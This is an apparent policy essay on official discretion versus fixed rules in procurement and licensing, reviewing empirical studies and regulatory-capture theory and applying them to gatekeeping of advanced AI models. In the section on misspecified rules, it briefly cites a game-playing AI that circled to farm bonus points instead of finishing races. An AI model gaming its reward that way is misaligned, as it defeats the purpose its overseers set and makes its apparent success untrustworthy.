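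A firm may keep winning contracts because it is a crony or because it is a reliable builder. In a summary for the economics site VoxEU, the three economists give some reasons to favour reliability. Past winners that buyers chose again delivered their current works faster, and firms with better records were more likely to win other auctions. In the main sample, discretion did not affect the number of bidders, the discounts they offered or most measures of how the work went. Some signs of longer delays disappeared in further checks, and among contracts closest to the threshold, works finished sooner under discretion. But the economists had dropped road works from the sample because the values of those contracts bunched near the threshold. The results therefore cover only kinds of work in which buyers were not visibly manipulating values, where discretion may be safest.

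*Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement* (Baltrunaite, Giorgiantonio and colleagues, 2017) reached a gloomier conclusion by studying a change in Italian law. In July 2011, Italy raised the limit for negotiated contracts, in which officials consult chosen firms and bargain over terms, from €500,000 to €1 million. The researchers examined 9,079 municipal works contracts worth between €200,000 and €800,000. They compared how outcomes changed after 2011 for contracts above the old limit and for those below it, which removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession.

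The reform increased the use of negotiated procedures by 16 percentage points. It also raised the share of contracts won by politically connected firms by 3.6 points, against an average of 8 per cent. A firm counted as connected if it had a current or former local politician among its managers or shareholders. Under the reform, winning firms' labour productivity before the contract was lower by about 9 per cent of the average. Excluding contracts within €25,000 of the old limit, where manipulation was most likely, barely changed these estimates.

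The researchers also found that fewer firms took part after the reform, but connected firms were no more common among the losing bidders than before. Officials had apparently favoured connected firms when picking the winner rather than when drawing up the list of bidders.

It is harder to say whether the public got worse buildings. The discounts towns obtained did not change. Only 42 per cent of contracts had information on how the work went, and the reform cut that share by nearly seven points. Officials with more discretion reported less about how they used it, which made their decisions harder to judge.

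Baltrunaite and colleagues get results broadly similar to those of Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo when they examine the same outcomes, such as cost overruns and whether the winner is local. Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from looking at different outcomes. For example, a town may pass over a better builder for a connected, less productive firm that still finishes the school on time.

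*Procurement with Manipulation*, a later study by Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues (2022), examines the contracts that bunch, using data on about 10,000 Italian public bodies between 2000 and 2005. Contracts bunched below thresholds of €200,000 and €300,000 at bodies run by appointed officials, such as ministries and the road authority, but not at those run by elected ones. The appointed officials were breaking the law, yet the contracts they manipulated had shorter delays and smaller cost overruns, and went to firms at less risk of financial failure. Fewer firms bid, and the effect on discounts was mixed. When a reform in 2006 reduced discretion, results got worse, especially at the bodies run by appointed officials.

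The researchers suggest that voters deter elected officials from bending the rules. But Baltrunaite and colleagues found a clear spike below €500,000 only a few years later among municipalities, which have elected leaders. If elections restrained manipulation in Italy, they did not do so at every threshold.

Decarolis, Fisman, Pinotti and Vannutelli study corruption itself in *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement* (2025), which also covers Italy. In an earlier version, they found that discretion could improve contract outcomes even where it increased the risk of corruption.

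### More scrutiny and worse results in the United States

Carril (2019), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, studied US federal contracts from 2006 to 2016. Officials could work from informal quotations for contracts below a threshold value, but above it they had to write an evaluation plan, score proposals against that plan and prepare for formal protests from losing firms. The threshold rose from $100,000 to $150,000 at the start of the 2011 fiscal year, and the bunching of contracts just below it shifted to the new level about a year later.

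The higher threshold also led to about 4,100 more contracts a year and more than $500 million in additional spending. Some agencies had apparently been abandoning purchases to avoid the longer procedure. A study of completed contracts alone would miss this drawback of rules, because abandoned purchases leave no contract.

Contracts between $100,000 and $150,000 went better once they qualified for the lighter procedure. Average cost overruns fell by about $2,800, or 32 per cent, and delays by 5.7 days, or 7 per cent. The government terminated fewer contracts early. The gain on an index combining five measures was small, at about 0.03 standard deviations.

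The contracts in that range differed before and after the change, because some had moved up from below $100,000 and others would not have existed under the old threshold. Carril argues that this does not explain the improvement, partly because the results barely changed when he compared purchases of the same product by the same office. He also measures how smoothly a contract ran, not how good the product was, although the two tended to go together in a sample of 390 government computing projects.

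Carril then estimates a model with two kinds of official, those who share the agency's aims and those who overpay through corruption or inefficiency. In the model, the first kind handles over 82 per cent of contracts, the longer procedure costs an average of $12,800 per contract, and the best threshold is $345,000. Carril infers the 82 per cent largely from the fact that contracts got worse when officials lost discretion, so it is not separate evidence that good officials explain that result. The $345,000 threshold is based on what contracts are worth to the agencies that buy them, which may differ from what they are worth to citizens.

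### Higher prices in Hungary, fewer bidders in Colombia

*Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (2024), by Ferenc Szucs, examines Hungarian purchases of goods and services. According to Coviello and colleagues' summary of an earlier version, officials who manipulated contract values to gain discretion paid higher prices and chose less efficient, politically connected suppliers. In the Czech Republic, Ján Palguta and Filip Pertold found more contracts going to firms with anonymous owners. Neither study had data on delays and overruns, where the Italian and American studies found benefits.

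A high price can mean that an official wasted money or bought something better. Suppose officials with discretion pay 10 per cent more, and better quality is worth four of those ten points. A study that recorded only prices would count all ten points as waste, and one that recorded only quality would miss the six that were wasted.

In Colombia, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño estimated that contracts bunched just below the tender threshold attracted an average of 3.5 bidders, compared with 7.0 for contracts just above it. The winning bids were 4.6 per cent below the estimated value, compared with 8.7 per cent below for contracts above the threshold. Colombian law lets officials enlarge a contract by up to half after awarding it, and 46 per cent of the bunched contracts ended up above the threshold.

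These comparisons do not prove that discretion caused the difference, because officials chose which contracts to move. But bunched contracts had almost as many bidders as contracts of the same size that nobody seems to have manipulated, which suggests that the drop in competition comes with the lighter procedure itself. At the lower threshold, the number of bidders hardly changed, but 29 per cent of the bunched contracts went to one of the buyer's regular suppliers, compared with 19 per cent of contracts just above it.

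Colombia also narrows discretion at set times. From four months before a presidential election until the second round, most public bodies may not award contracts directly to a supplier of their choice. Direct contracts fell by 95 per cent during these bans, but in the two weeks beforehand officials signed about three times as many as in the same weeks of other years. During the bans they also made 18 per cent more small purchases, using the procedure in which bunching is most common. A temporary ban on discretion may therefore change when and how officials use discretion more than how much they use it.

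### When discretion helped and when it did harm

| Setting | Choice of supplier and price | What happened after the award |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, works around a threshold | More repeat winners, same discounts | Mostly no difference |
| Italy, 2011 reform | More connected and less productive winners, same discounts | Mostly unreported |
| Italy, manipulated contracts, 2000–2005 | Fewer bidders, financially safer winners, mixed discounts | Shorter delays, smaller overruns |
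| United States, 2011 threshold change | Not part of the comparison | Shorter delays, smaller overruns |
| Hungary | Higher prices, connected and less efficient suppliers | Not measured |
| Czech Republic | More contracts to firms with anonymous owners | Not measured |
| Colombia, tender threshold | Half as many bidders, smaller discounts | Many contracts enlarged |

Most of the evidence against discretion concerns who won contracts and what the government paid, while most of the evidence for it concerns delivery. The same contract can show both effects, since an official who calls a familiar firm gives up some competition but may get a builder who turns up on time. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on why the official called that firm, and the studies offer some help in predicting that.

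The clearest evidence is on the quality of officials, because Baltrunaite and colleagues could compare towns that faced the same reform at the same time. The rise in connected winners and the fall in productivity occurred mainly in towns with more corruption, less educated politicians and staff, or fewer than 50,000 residents. Small towns rarely have a specialist purchasing office. Because these characteristics often go together, the comparison cannot show whether honesty or competence matters more. The distinction matters to a government choosing a remedy, since training can help incompetent staff but might only help corrupt officials hide what they do.

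Oversight probably matters too, though the evidence is weaker. Coviello and colleagues note that results were better in Italy and the United States than in Hungary and the Czech Republic. They attribute this to the first two countries' institutions, and note that Italy monitors contracts unusually closely. But the comparison covers only four countries, and the studies measured different outcomes in them. Whether officials are elected or appointed is also a poor guide to how much they bunch. In Italy, the officials who bunched were appointed, whereas in Colombia, local governments with elected leaders bunched more than national agencies at the lower threshold, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in what they bought. Colombian mayors cannot run for immediate re-election, which may make them less accountable to voters. Yet mayors who had won narrowly bunched about as much as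 those who had won easily.

It also helps if officials and their supervisors can see how a decision turned out. An Italian buyer who rehires a builder, for example, has seen how the last job went. Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo argue for combining freedom before the award with checks on performance afterwards. Reporting fell after the 2011 reform, which shows why those checks must be mandatory. If a legislature widens discretion without requiring officials to record results, it may no longer be able to tell whether the change was wise.

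The effect of more discretion also depends on the starting point, since the same increase could help an overregulated agency but harm one that already has wide discretion. Italy regulates public purchasing more strictly than most countries, so a little more freedom there may remove only the least useful steps. The three economists warn in VoxEU that discretion may do more harm in countries with looser rules.

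### How far this applies to licensing dangerous technology

A company that vets thousands of security firms for access to a restricted AI model has much in common with a public buyer. It deals with some applicants repeatedly and can close an account it should not have approved. If it records what customers do with the model, it can learn which ones it was right to trust. The findings on repeat suppliers suggest that its staff could use some discretion well, but also that well-connected firms might benefit from that discretion.

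The comparison is weaker for a government that decides whether anyone may release a new kind of model or build a new kind of reactor. It might make five such decisions a year, and the outcome it worries about most is rare. Suppose serious accidents follow 1 per cent of approvals under fixed criteria and 2 per cent under discretion. By the usual statistical conventions, researchers would need about 2,300 approvals under each system to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At five a year, collecting both sets would take more than 900 years. Researchers studying purchasing can detect a 7 per cent change in delays because governments sign many contracts and delays are common.

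An average can also mislead when one mistake outweighs all the other decisions. Discretion that saves an average of $2,800 per contract is worth having if the worst contract wastes a few hundred thousand dollars, but the same average saving on licences would not justify discretion if one licence led to a disaster. Carril's estimates leave out research and development contracts, which follow special rules and would have been the closest match to untested technology.

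Licensing officials also have different incentives from purchasing officials. An honest purchasing official has a reason to want good computers or roads because the official's own agency will use them. A licensing official has no such stake in a useful product, and so has even more reason to refuse when superiors punish only harmful approvals. Licensing refusals are harder to assess too. A town that turns down a builder can still see how the school turns out when another firm builds it, but nobody observes the harm prevented or the benefit lost when a regulator turns down a model.

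Bunching is likely at licensing gates too, but applicants would do more of it. In purchasing, the official often sets the number that decides which rules apply. At an AI gate, that number might be a test score or the computing power a developer used, and the developer would have the most control over it.

The Gujarat study comes closest to something a technology regulator could copy directly. A gatekeeper that has approved too many users to audit them all, perhaps thousands, could let its auditors choose most of their targets and assign the rest at random. If the chosen audits kept finding more serious misuse than the random ones, the auditors' judgement would be helping to find misuse. If they did not, the gatekeeper would have a reason to replace that judgement with a rule. The random audits would also let it estimate how much misuse there is among users whom nobody suspects.

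## How licensing comes to serve firms or officials instead of the public

When Italian towns gained more freedom to choose their builders, politically connected firms won more of the contracts. The records do not show whether the firms courted the officials or the officials expected something from the firms. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's. Rent extraction occurs when officials use their power to refuse in order to obtain money, favours or obedience. Capture protects firms that already have access, while rent extraction exploits them, so a remedy for one may not address the other.

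### Firms that want a gate

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, and that they most want control over the entry of new rivals. He gave the example of the American oil industry, which sought import limits that cost consumers about $5 billion a year, when $2.5 billion in cash would have suited it equally well. He explained that existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refiner it attracted.

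Stigler took his examples from federal licensing. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new major airline start since 1938. Road haulage grew greatly after the Second World War, but the number of licensed carriers fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959. When Stigler wrote, more than 5,000 applications for new licences were still arriving a year.

Existing firms gain from such a gate, while customers and would-be rivals lose. Suppose a licensing rule brings each of 20 firms an extra $400,000 a year and costs each of a million customers $10. Customers lose $10 million in total, and the firms gain $8 million. But a firm can spend much of its $400,000 on lobbying for the rule and still profit, while a customer who spends an afternoon opposing it gives up time worth more than $10.

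The theory therefore predicts strict licensing where sellers are organised and buyers are scattered. Stigler tested it on the dates when US states began to license eleven occupations. It fitted vets well, since their customers are livestock farmers, who can organise, and states with a lot of livestock licensed vets later. But more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, and he admitted that the results were not robust. His evidence also could not support his claim that industry acquires regulation "as a rule". A fiftieth-anniversary critique on the economics site ProMarket puts this overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses.

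### Officials who balance firms against voters

Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's at Chicago, explained in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) why an industry rarely gets everything it wants. His regulator seeks political support, which rises with the industry's profits and falls with the price that customers pay. Write M for support, p for the price and π for profit. The regulator chooses the price at which

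∂M/∂p + (∂M/∂π)(dπ/dp) = 0.

The first term is negative because customers resent higher prices. The second must therefore be positive, which means a higher price would still raise profit. So the regulator sets the price below what a monopolist would charge.

Suppose firms have no costs and can sell 100 − p units at price p. A monopolist would charge 50 and earn 2,500. Now suppose a dollar of benefit to customers brings the regulator half as much support as a dollar of profit. The price that wins the regulator the most support is then about 33, a third below the monopoly price, but profit falls by only 11 per cent, to about 2,222. This is because the first price cuts benefit customers a good deal while barely reducing profit.

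A gatekeeper can lower prices by admitting a few more firms. Peltzman's theory predicts compromises, such as a gatekeeper who protects incumbents but admits enough newcomers to keep customers from complaining. A few new entrants are therefore poor evidence that a gate serves the public.

A benefit to incumbents does not prove that licensing fails to serve the public. Peltzman later read Stigler's thesis less absolutely, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He pointed out that even rules that do good on balance can reduce competition. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and the expense of complying with the US banking reforms of 2010 drove many small banks out of business.

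### Officials who keep quiet

An agency that knows little may approve whatever the applicant proposes, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. Another danger arises when the agency knows a lot, because a firm can reward it for reporting nothing. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) analyses this problem for a legislature that relies on an agency to find out about a firm.

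Suppose reactor operators must install a safety system and may recover a fixed $100 million for it from their electricity customers. The system costs some operators $100 million and others $60 million. An operator with the lower cost keeps $40 million as long as the regulator does not tell the legislature. The operator could offer the regulator's staff up to that amount to stay silent, perhaps as well-paid jobs later. Both would gain at the customers' expense.

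The legislature could outbid the operator by rewarding staff who report low costs. It could also make their silence worth less to the operator by letting operators recover only their actual costs plus a tenth of the amount by which those costs fall below $100 million. The low-cost operator would then keep $4 million instead of $40 million, but operators would have less reason to look for a cheaper system. Laffont and Tirole predict this sort of compromise, in which the threat of collusion leads legislatures to give regulated firms weaker incentives.

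They also find that an interest group has more power when it benefits from keeping the legislature uninformed. At a release gate for AI models, a developer who wanted a failed safety test to go unreported would therefore have more power than a rival who wanted the result known.

### Officials who share the industry's outlook

Officials can favour an industry without taking its money or wanting a job in it. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) calls influence that works through officials' beliefs "cultural capture". In the years before the 2007–2008 financial crisis, US regulators let banks hold less capital against complex financial products, and the Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they had. Kwak suggests that the industry had persuaded many regulators that these policies served the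 public, partly because people absorb the views of those they admire and meet often.

Dependence on expertise has a similar effect. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner describes how interest groups can swamp an agency with complicated submissions, all of which it must legally consider. American aviation officials relied on Boeing's own employees to do much of the certification of its aircraft.

Industry gains here too, and the public bears the risk, but the official does not have to gain anything. The theory predicts that bias will be worst in technical fields where most experts work for the industry, and that bans on gifts or later industry jobs will not remove it. It is also the hardest of these theories to test, because an official who has absorbed a bank's opinions looks much like one who has weighed the evidence and agreed with the bank.

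### Officials who sell permission

Stigler described regulation as something industries buy from politicians, and noted that a political party with no serious competitor could "exact a higher price". In 1987, Fred McChesney argued that politicians can also threaten an industry with a harmful law and collect contributions for dropping it. When the threat works, no law passes, so anyone who studies only enacted regulations will miss it.

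Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny examined the sale of permits in *Corruption* (1993). To illustrate their argument, suppose 100 firms would enter a trade if entry were free, and one drops out for every $1,000 in bribes that officials demand from each firm. A single official who controls entry makes the most by asking each firm for $50,000. Fifty firms pay, for a total of $2.5 million.

If each firm needs permits from two officials who do not coordinate, each official asks for a bribe of about $33,000. A firm now pays a total of about $67,000, only 33 firms enter, and the officials collect about $2.2 million between them. Everyone is worse off, because neither official cares that asking for more drives away the other's customers. If instead either official can issue the same permit, they undercut each other and the bribe falls towards zero.

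Adding more agencies to an approval process can therefore make extraction worse, and letting applicants choose between agencies can reduce it. But officials who compete for applicants may also lower safety standards to attract them. Kwak describes a US banking regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, that seemed to attract fee-paying banks by promising to go easy on them.

Simeon Djankov, Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer looked for signs of extraction across 85 countries in *The Regulation of Entry* (2002). They counted the official procedures needed to start an ordinary business legally, which ranged from two in Canada to 21 in the Dominican Republic. Countries with heavier entry rules had more corruption and larger unofficial economies, but not better products or services, as one would expect if the procedures mainly benefited officials.

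A comparison between countries cannot prove that the procedures caused the corruption, since a badly run state may produce both. The study also covered ordinary start-ups, where a wrongly admitted firm does little harm, so its findings are more relevant to whether a bakery should need 21 approvals than to whether a reactor should.

### Why removing discretion moves the problem

A legislature that distrusts its officials may replace their judgement with fixed criteria, but firms can lobby the people who write the criteria. In the early 1930s, when American railways were losing freight to lorries, Texas and Louisiana let a lorry carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. These limits protected the railways even though they left inspectors no discretion.

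Public and private interests can both influence a weight limit for lorries. Stigler found that states allowed heavier lorries where farmers owned more of them, where railway journeys were longer and lorries therefore threatened the railways less, and where the roads were better. The condition of the roads is a good reason for a limit and the railways' profits are not, but a driver could not tell from the limit how much each had contributed.

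Firms can capture the lawmakers who write licensing rules as well as the officials who exercise discretion over licenses. Removing that discretion therefore moves the problem to the writing of the rules, and each of the abuses described so far can still occur in some form.

| Abuse | When officials have discretion | When a fixed rule replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Firms seek protection from rivals | They press officials to refuse newcomers | They press lawmakers for criteria that newcomers cannot meet |
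| Officials conceal what they know | They overlook an applicant's failings | They withhold facts that would lead lawmakers to tighten the rule |
| Officials share the industry's outlook | They give familiar firms the benefit of the doubt | They let industry assumptions determine the threshold |
| Officials sell permission | They delay until the applicant pays | They charge for speed at each required step, or threaten to change the rule |

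Moving capture from individual decisions to the writing of rules can still be worthwhile, because opponents can concentrate on one public fight over a rule's wording, whereas nobody can follow thousands of separate decisions. But while a captured official may soon retire, a captured rule affects every applicant until somebody repeals it, and the firms it protects will defend it.

Fixed rules do not always favour the largest firms. When the US government shared out rights to import oil in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, and the largest got 3.8 per cent. Stigler attributed this to small firms having more influence in politics than in the market.

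### What it takes to show capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that scholars and commentators are far too quick to blame capture for regulatory decisions they dislike. One example is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission. The wise course, he wrote, was "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it." Scholars have quoted this for decades as proof that the railways captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss argue that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected to happen.

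Under their definition, capture happens when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interest. Someone who alleges capture therefore has to give a defensible account of what the public interest required and show that policy moved away from it in the industry's favour. They also have to show that the industry intended to cause that move and acted to do so, and Olney's letter is evidence only of the intent.

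Kwak describes a credit-card case that shows how demanding this is. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over late fees that she said broke California law. During the litigation, the federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under that definition, Citibank had to obey only the law of South Dakota, where it had based its credit-card business because of the state's favourable rules. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won.

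The timing looks bad, but it is hard to say what the public interest required. Strict state limits protect cardholders from high fees, while a single set of rules may make credit cheaper by sparing banks the expense of complying with fifty different sets. Even public authorities disagreed, with twenty-five states supporting Smiley and fifteen supporting Citibank. The decision clearly favoured the bank, but nobody can show that it moved policy away from the public interest without a settled account of what that interest is.

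The evidence of industry action is also incomplete. The American Bankers Association backed Citibank in court, but the regulator may have believed its reading of the statute was correct. The charge of capture is plausible but unproven. Evidence of a pattern would strengthen it, and Kwak places the case within a long campaign by the same regulator to free national banks from state law.

His account of IndyMac, a mortgage lender, comes closer to passing. The Office of Thrift Supervision let IndyMac backdate a capital injection, which made the lender look sounder than it was and spared it extra restrictions. Because the office was departing from rules it was supposed to enforce, there is much less room to argue about what the public interest required. Published criteria make capture easier to prove for the same reason, provided the criteria are sound.

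### Patent examiners and the firms that later hire them

Researchers can learn more when officials make many similar decisions about files they did not choose. The US patent office assigns each application to a specialised unit, which allocates it more or less at random to one of its examiners. Examiners earn roughly $75,000 to $104,000 after two years. Many then leave for law firms that file patent applications, where a qualified lawyer can start on as much as $160,000. Supervisors must approve junior examiners' decisions but seldom look at them closely.

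Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to those examiners' later employers. Examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for law firms that later hired them. The lower figure comes from comparing how each examiner treated different firms and adjusting for each firm's overall success rate, so a generous examiner or an unusually good firm cannot explain it.

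Several findings count against the possibility that examiners favoured firms because they respected their work, and later joined them for the same reason. Examiners who left were also more lenient, by about 5 points in the strictest comparison, towards firms that did not hire them but had offices in the same postal district as the firm that did. They were more lenient towards firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to look for work, while examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern. Leniency towards future employers was also greater in years when firms were hiring many examiners.

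The extra patents seem to have been worse. Later patents cited those granted to an examiner's future employer 21 to 27 per cent less often than other patents. Citations are a rough measure of quality, but one would expect lower quality if examiners had relaxed their standards.

These results are stronger evidence of a shift away from equal treatment than of intent by industry. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that an unspoken understanding or a social norm would produce the same figures, even if no firm had made a deal with anyone. They also do not recommend banning examiners from moving to industry. A ban could deter able people from becoming examiners, and the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder. Earlier research on bank examiners tended not to find capture, and one study found that law firms defending companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission hired its harsher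 prosecutors, so a revolving door can reward toughness when future employers value it.

### Political donations and tariff exemptions

In 2018 the first Trump administration imposed tariffs on Chinese goods and let importers apply to the Office of the US Trade Representative for exemptions. The office had published criteria for its decisions, such as whether the product was available from outside China, but had no effective outside oversight. Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, studied 7,015 applications from publicly traded companies, of which the office approved 14.6 per cent.

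Companies that met the criteria were more likely to win approval, but political donations and lobbying also affected the outcome. The researchers measured donations relative to each company's size. An increase of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much companies differ, raised the chance of approval by 3.9 percentage points if the money went to Republicans and lowered it by 3.4 points if it went to Democrats. A similar increase in lobbying raised the chance by 2.2 points, though this result weakened when the researchers accounted for each company's number of employees. Approval added about $51 million to the stock-market value of a typical company in the sample.

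The companies donated during the 2016 election campaign, about two years before the tariffs, so they were probably not trying to win exemptions. It is also unlikely that donors did better because they gave officials better information, which might explain why Republican donors did well but not why Democratic donors did worse than companies that gave nothing.

The timing and the penalties make this a poor fit for capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. The exemptions moved away from their stated purpose, but nothing suggests that importers as an industry planned it. Rewarding supporters and penalizing opponents looks more like officials using their power to refuse exemptions as a way to gain political loyalty. Companies that saw the pattern would have had reason to donate differently next time.

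The same administration ran a separate exemption scheme for steel and aluminium. The Commerce Department published the requests and invited objections, and an inspector general, an internal watchdog, oversaw its work. Fotak and colleagues matched 14,671 of those requests to companies and found no link between political spending and approval. This suggests that oversight can prevent favouritism even when the people in charge have partisan motives. It is not proof, because the department approved almost 89 per cent of these requests, which left much less room for favouritism. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers add that their findings concern a single administration.

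The China scheme also shows that published criteria achieve little on their own. The criteria influenced the decisions but did not determine them, and no independent body checked how officials applied the criteria.

### The capture charge in AI policy

Nobody has yet produced comparable statistics for decisions about AI. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies influencing what policymakers discussed, thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly that the industry would get weak regulation or none. They were giving informed opinions, and the US government was not yet deciding who could have new models, so there was little licensing to capture.

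By 2026, critics were also warning that AI regulation would be strict and would suit the largest companies. Dickinson applies Stigler's reasoning to laws written specially for new technologies. A badly designed law benefits a few large technology firms, which can organise to shape it, while everyone else bears a small part of the cost. *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), by Kristian Stout of ICLE, a law and economics research centre, similarly warns that the voluntary reviews set up in June could become a bottleneck that only the richest developers can get through. Stout also fears that a future administration could use the reviews to pressure developers over lawful content. This would be extraction, and large developers would have as much to fear from it as small ones.

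David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the best-known accusation. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed a law that would require outside testing of frontier models and let the government block risky training. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He had accused Anthropic of much the same thing in October 2025. Amodei replied at the time that the company had supported exempting developers with annual revenue below $500 million from SB 53, a California safety law.

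Sacks has a point about costs. If testing costs every developer $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.1 per cent of it on testing, while one with revenue of $50 million spends 20 per cent. Amodei's exemption helps the smaller company but does less for a challenger that has just outgrown the exemption and has to compete with companies many times its size.

An unequal burden does not prove capture, as Peltzman's examples from medicine and banking show. Amodei's public campaign shows that Anthropic wants regulation and is acting to get it, but not whether the regulation would serve the public, and a proposal that has not been enacted has not changed policy. Anyone alleging capture should be able to point to better evidence, namely a specific requirement that would do little to reduce risk, that Anthropic already met, and that its rivals could meet only at great expense.

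### Why leading firms might prefer discretion

Sacks's accusation assumes that a large company gains most from having rules written into law. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) makes nearly the opposite argument. In a "chokepoint state", the executive governs by controlling access to things others need, such as money, goods or technology, and uses that control to reward allies and punish enemies. The June order would let the government and developers choose "trusted partners" to receive the most advanced models early. It does not define the term or specify how long early access may last.

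Large AI companies have put billions of dollars into models and want protection from competitors. If they are confident of their influence in the White House, they may gain more from case-by-case decisions than from a statute that Congress debates in public and courts can enforce. The order also has agencies design the voluntary framework with AI developers, and mentions no other group. One law firm soon advised companies to approach the agencies early and try to become trusted partners.

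The argument explains why a company might welcome a gate with loose criteria, but it is difficult to test. OpenAI said it would press for mandatory evaluations of advanced models, which looks like a preference for rules. Just Security argues, however, that making the process mandatory would entrench the same companies even further. If support for discretion and support for binding law both count as signs of self-interest, we cannot tell from a company's stated preference which theory is right. Its position on particular terms, such as published criteria for trusted partners and a right of appeal for those left out, would be more informative.

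A company also has to expect to stay in favour. In the tariff scheme, the penalty for backing the wrong party was almost as large as the reward for backing the right one. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 applied to Anthropic even though it had frontier models. A company in that position has a selfish reason to want a statute, which would limit what officials could do to it as well as what its rivals could do without permission.

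## How fixed rules and thresholds fail

A statute protects developers from arbitrary officials only if its criteria remain sensible. Officials can rarely measure danger directly, so they measure something easier that they hope tracks it, such as a computer's speed or a company's age. The strongest argument against rule-bound gates is that these measures often stop tracking danger, sometimes because people deliberately work around them, and officials must still apply the rule.

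*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, calls a rule misspecified when it relies on a proxy, or measurable stand-in, that fails to serve the rule's purpose. The term comes from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, expecting it to win races. Instead, it learned to drive in circles and collect the same bonuses repeatedly, because that earned more points than finishing.

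### How a limit on supercomputers stopped working

In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of "supercomputers" to keep them away from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It defined supercomputers by their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1991, the threshold was 195 MTOPS.

The limit worked at first because the machines above it were the ones that worried the government. But computers made outside the United States soon became much faster, and the limit then cost American firms sales without keeping fast machines from anyone. The Clinton administration raised it to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, then three times in 2000, ending at 85,000. The final limit was about 436 times the original, having doubled roughly every year.

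By the late 1990s, buyers could link ordinary computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. Higher limits could not address this, because the rule measured each machine separately and the danger depended on how many a buyer could connect. Twenty machines rated at 6,000 MTOPS each, for example, have a combined rating of 120,000, yet none of them exceeds a limit of 85,000. A limit low enough to cover the individual machines would have covered ordinary commercial computers too.

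The government kept using MTOPS until 2006, although according to the paper the measure had borne no significant relation to its purpose for nearly seven years. An official with discretion could have asked why a buyer wanted twenty machines. But slow revision is partly to blame, since a government doesn't have to keep a numerical rule for seven years after it fails. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) describes updating as perhaps the most important element of an AI policy.

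### Applicants who design for the limit

The supercomputer limit would have gone out of date even if nobody had tried to evade it, but applicants can make a criterion fail faster. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the new versions in China as the A800 and H800. This resembles the bunching of contracts below a purchasing threshold, except that Nvidia changed the product, not just a number on a form.

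A year later, the department extended the restrictions to the new chips and waived the usual 30-day wait. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said that if companies redesigned a chip to get around a limit and it still enabled AI work, she would control it "the very next day".

If an agency corrects a rule that quickly, banning whatever a firm designs to comply, the firm cannot rely on the published limit, and Kydland and Prescott's problem returns. That may be acceptable for exports to a rival power, where the government wants firms to stay well clear of the limit. But it would discourage a security firm from spending $300,000 on an upgrade.

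An applicant that designs for a criterion does no harm when meeting the criterion requires what the gatekeeper wants. A firm that keeps session logs only because the rules require them still has the logs. Problems arise when meeting the criterion is easier than acquiring the quality it stands for. Before adopting a criterion, a gatekeeper can therefore ask what the easiest way to meet it would be.

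### Harmless cases inside the rule and harmful ones outside

In 2011, Nevada became the first US state to regulate driverless cars. Its law covered vehicles that used artificial intelligence, sensors and satellite positioning to drive themselves without "active intervention" by a person. Commentators soon noticed that this technically included new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and write a narrower definition.

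When Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992, it expected digital tape recorders to become common. The Act required royalties on digital recording equipment but excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. It was obsolete in less than six years. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court found that the law did not cover the player.

A rule can be worth keeping even if it handles some cases badly. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer pointed out that a speed limit of 55 miles per hour forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, yet drivers can follow it and police can enforce it far more consistently than an instruction to "drive safely". A critic who finds cases that a rule handles badly therefore also has to show that another rule, or an official's judgement, would handle them better.

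Rules are weakest against an adversary who studies the wording. In 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that followed an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so they were never "in orbit". These missiles could have reached the United States without passing through its early warning system, so the United States had to extend that system. The two countries did not agree on a better-worded ban until 1979.

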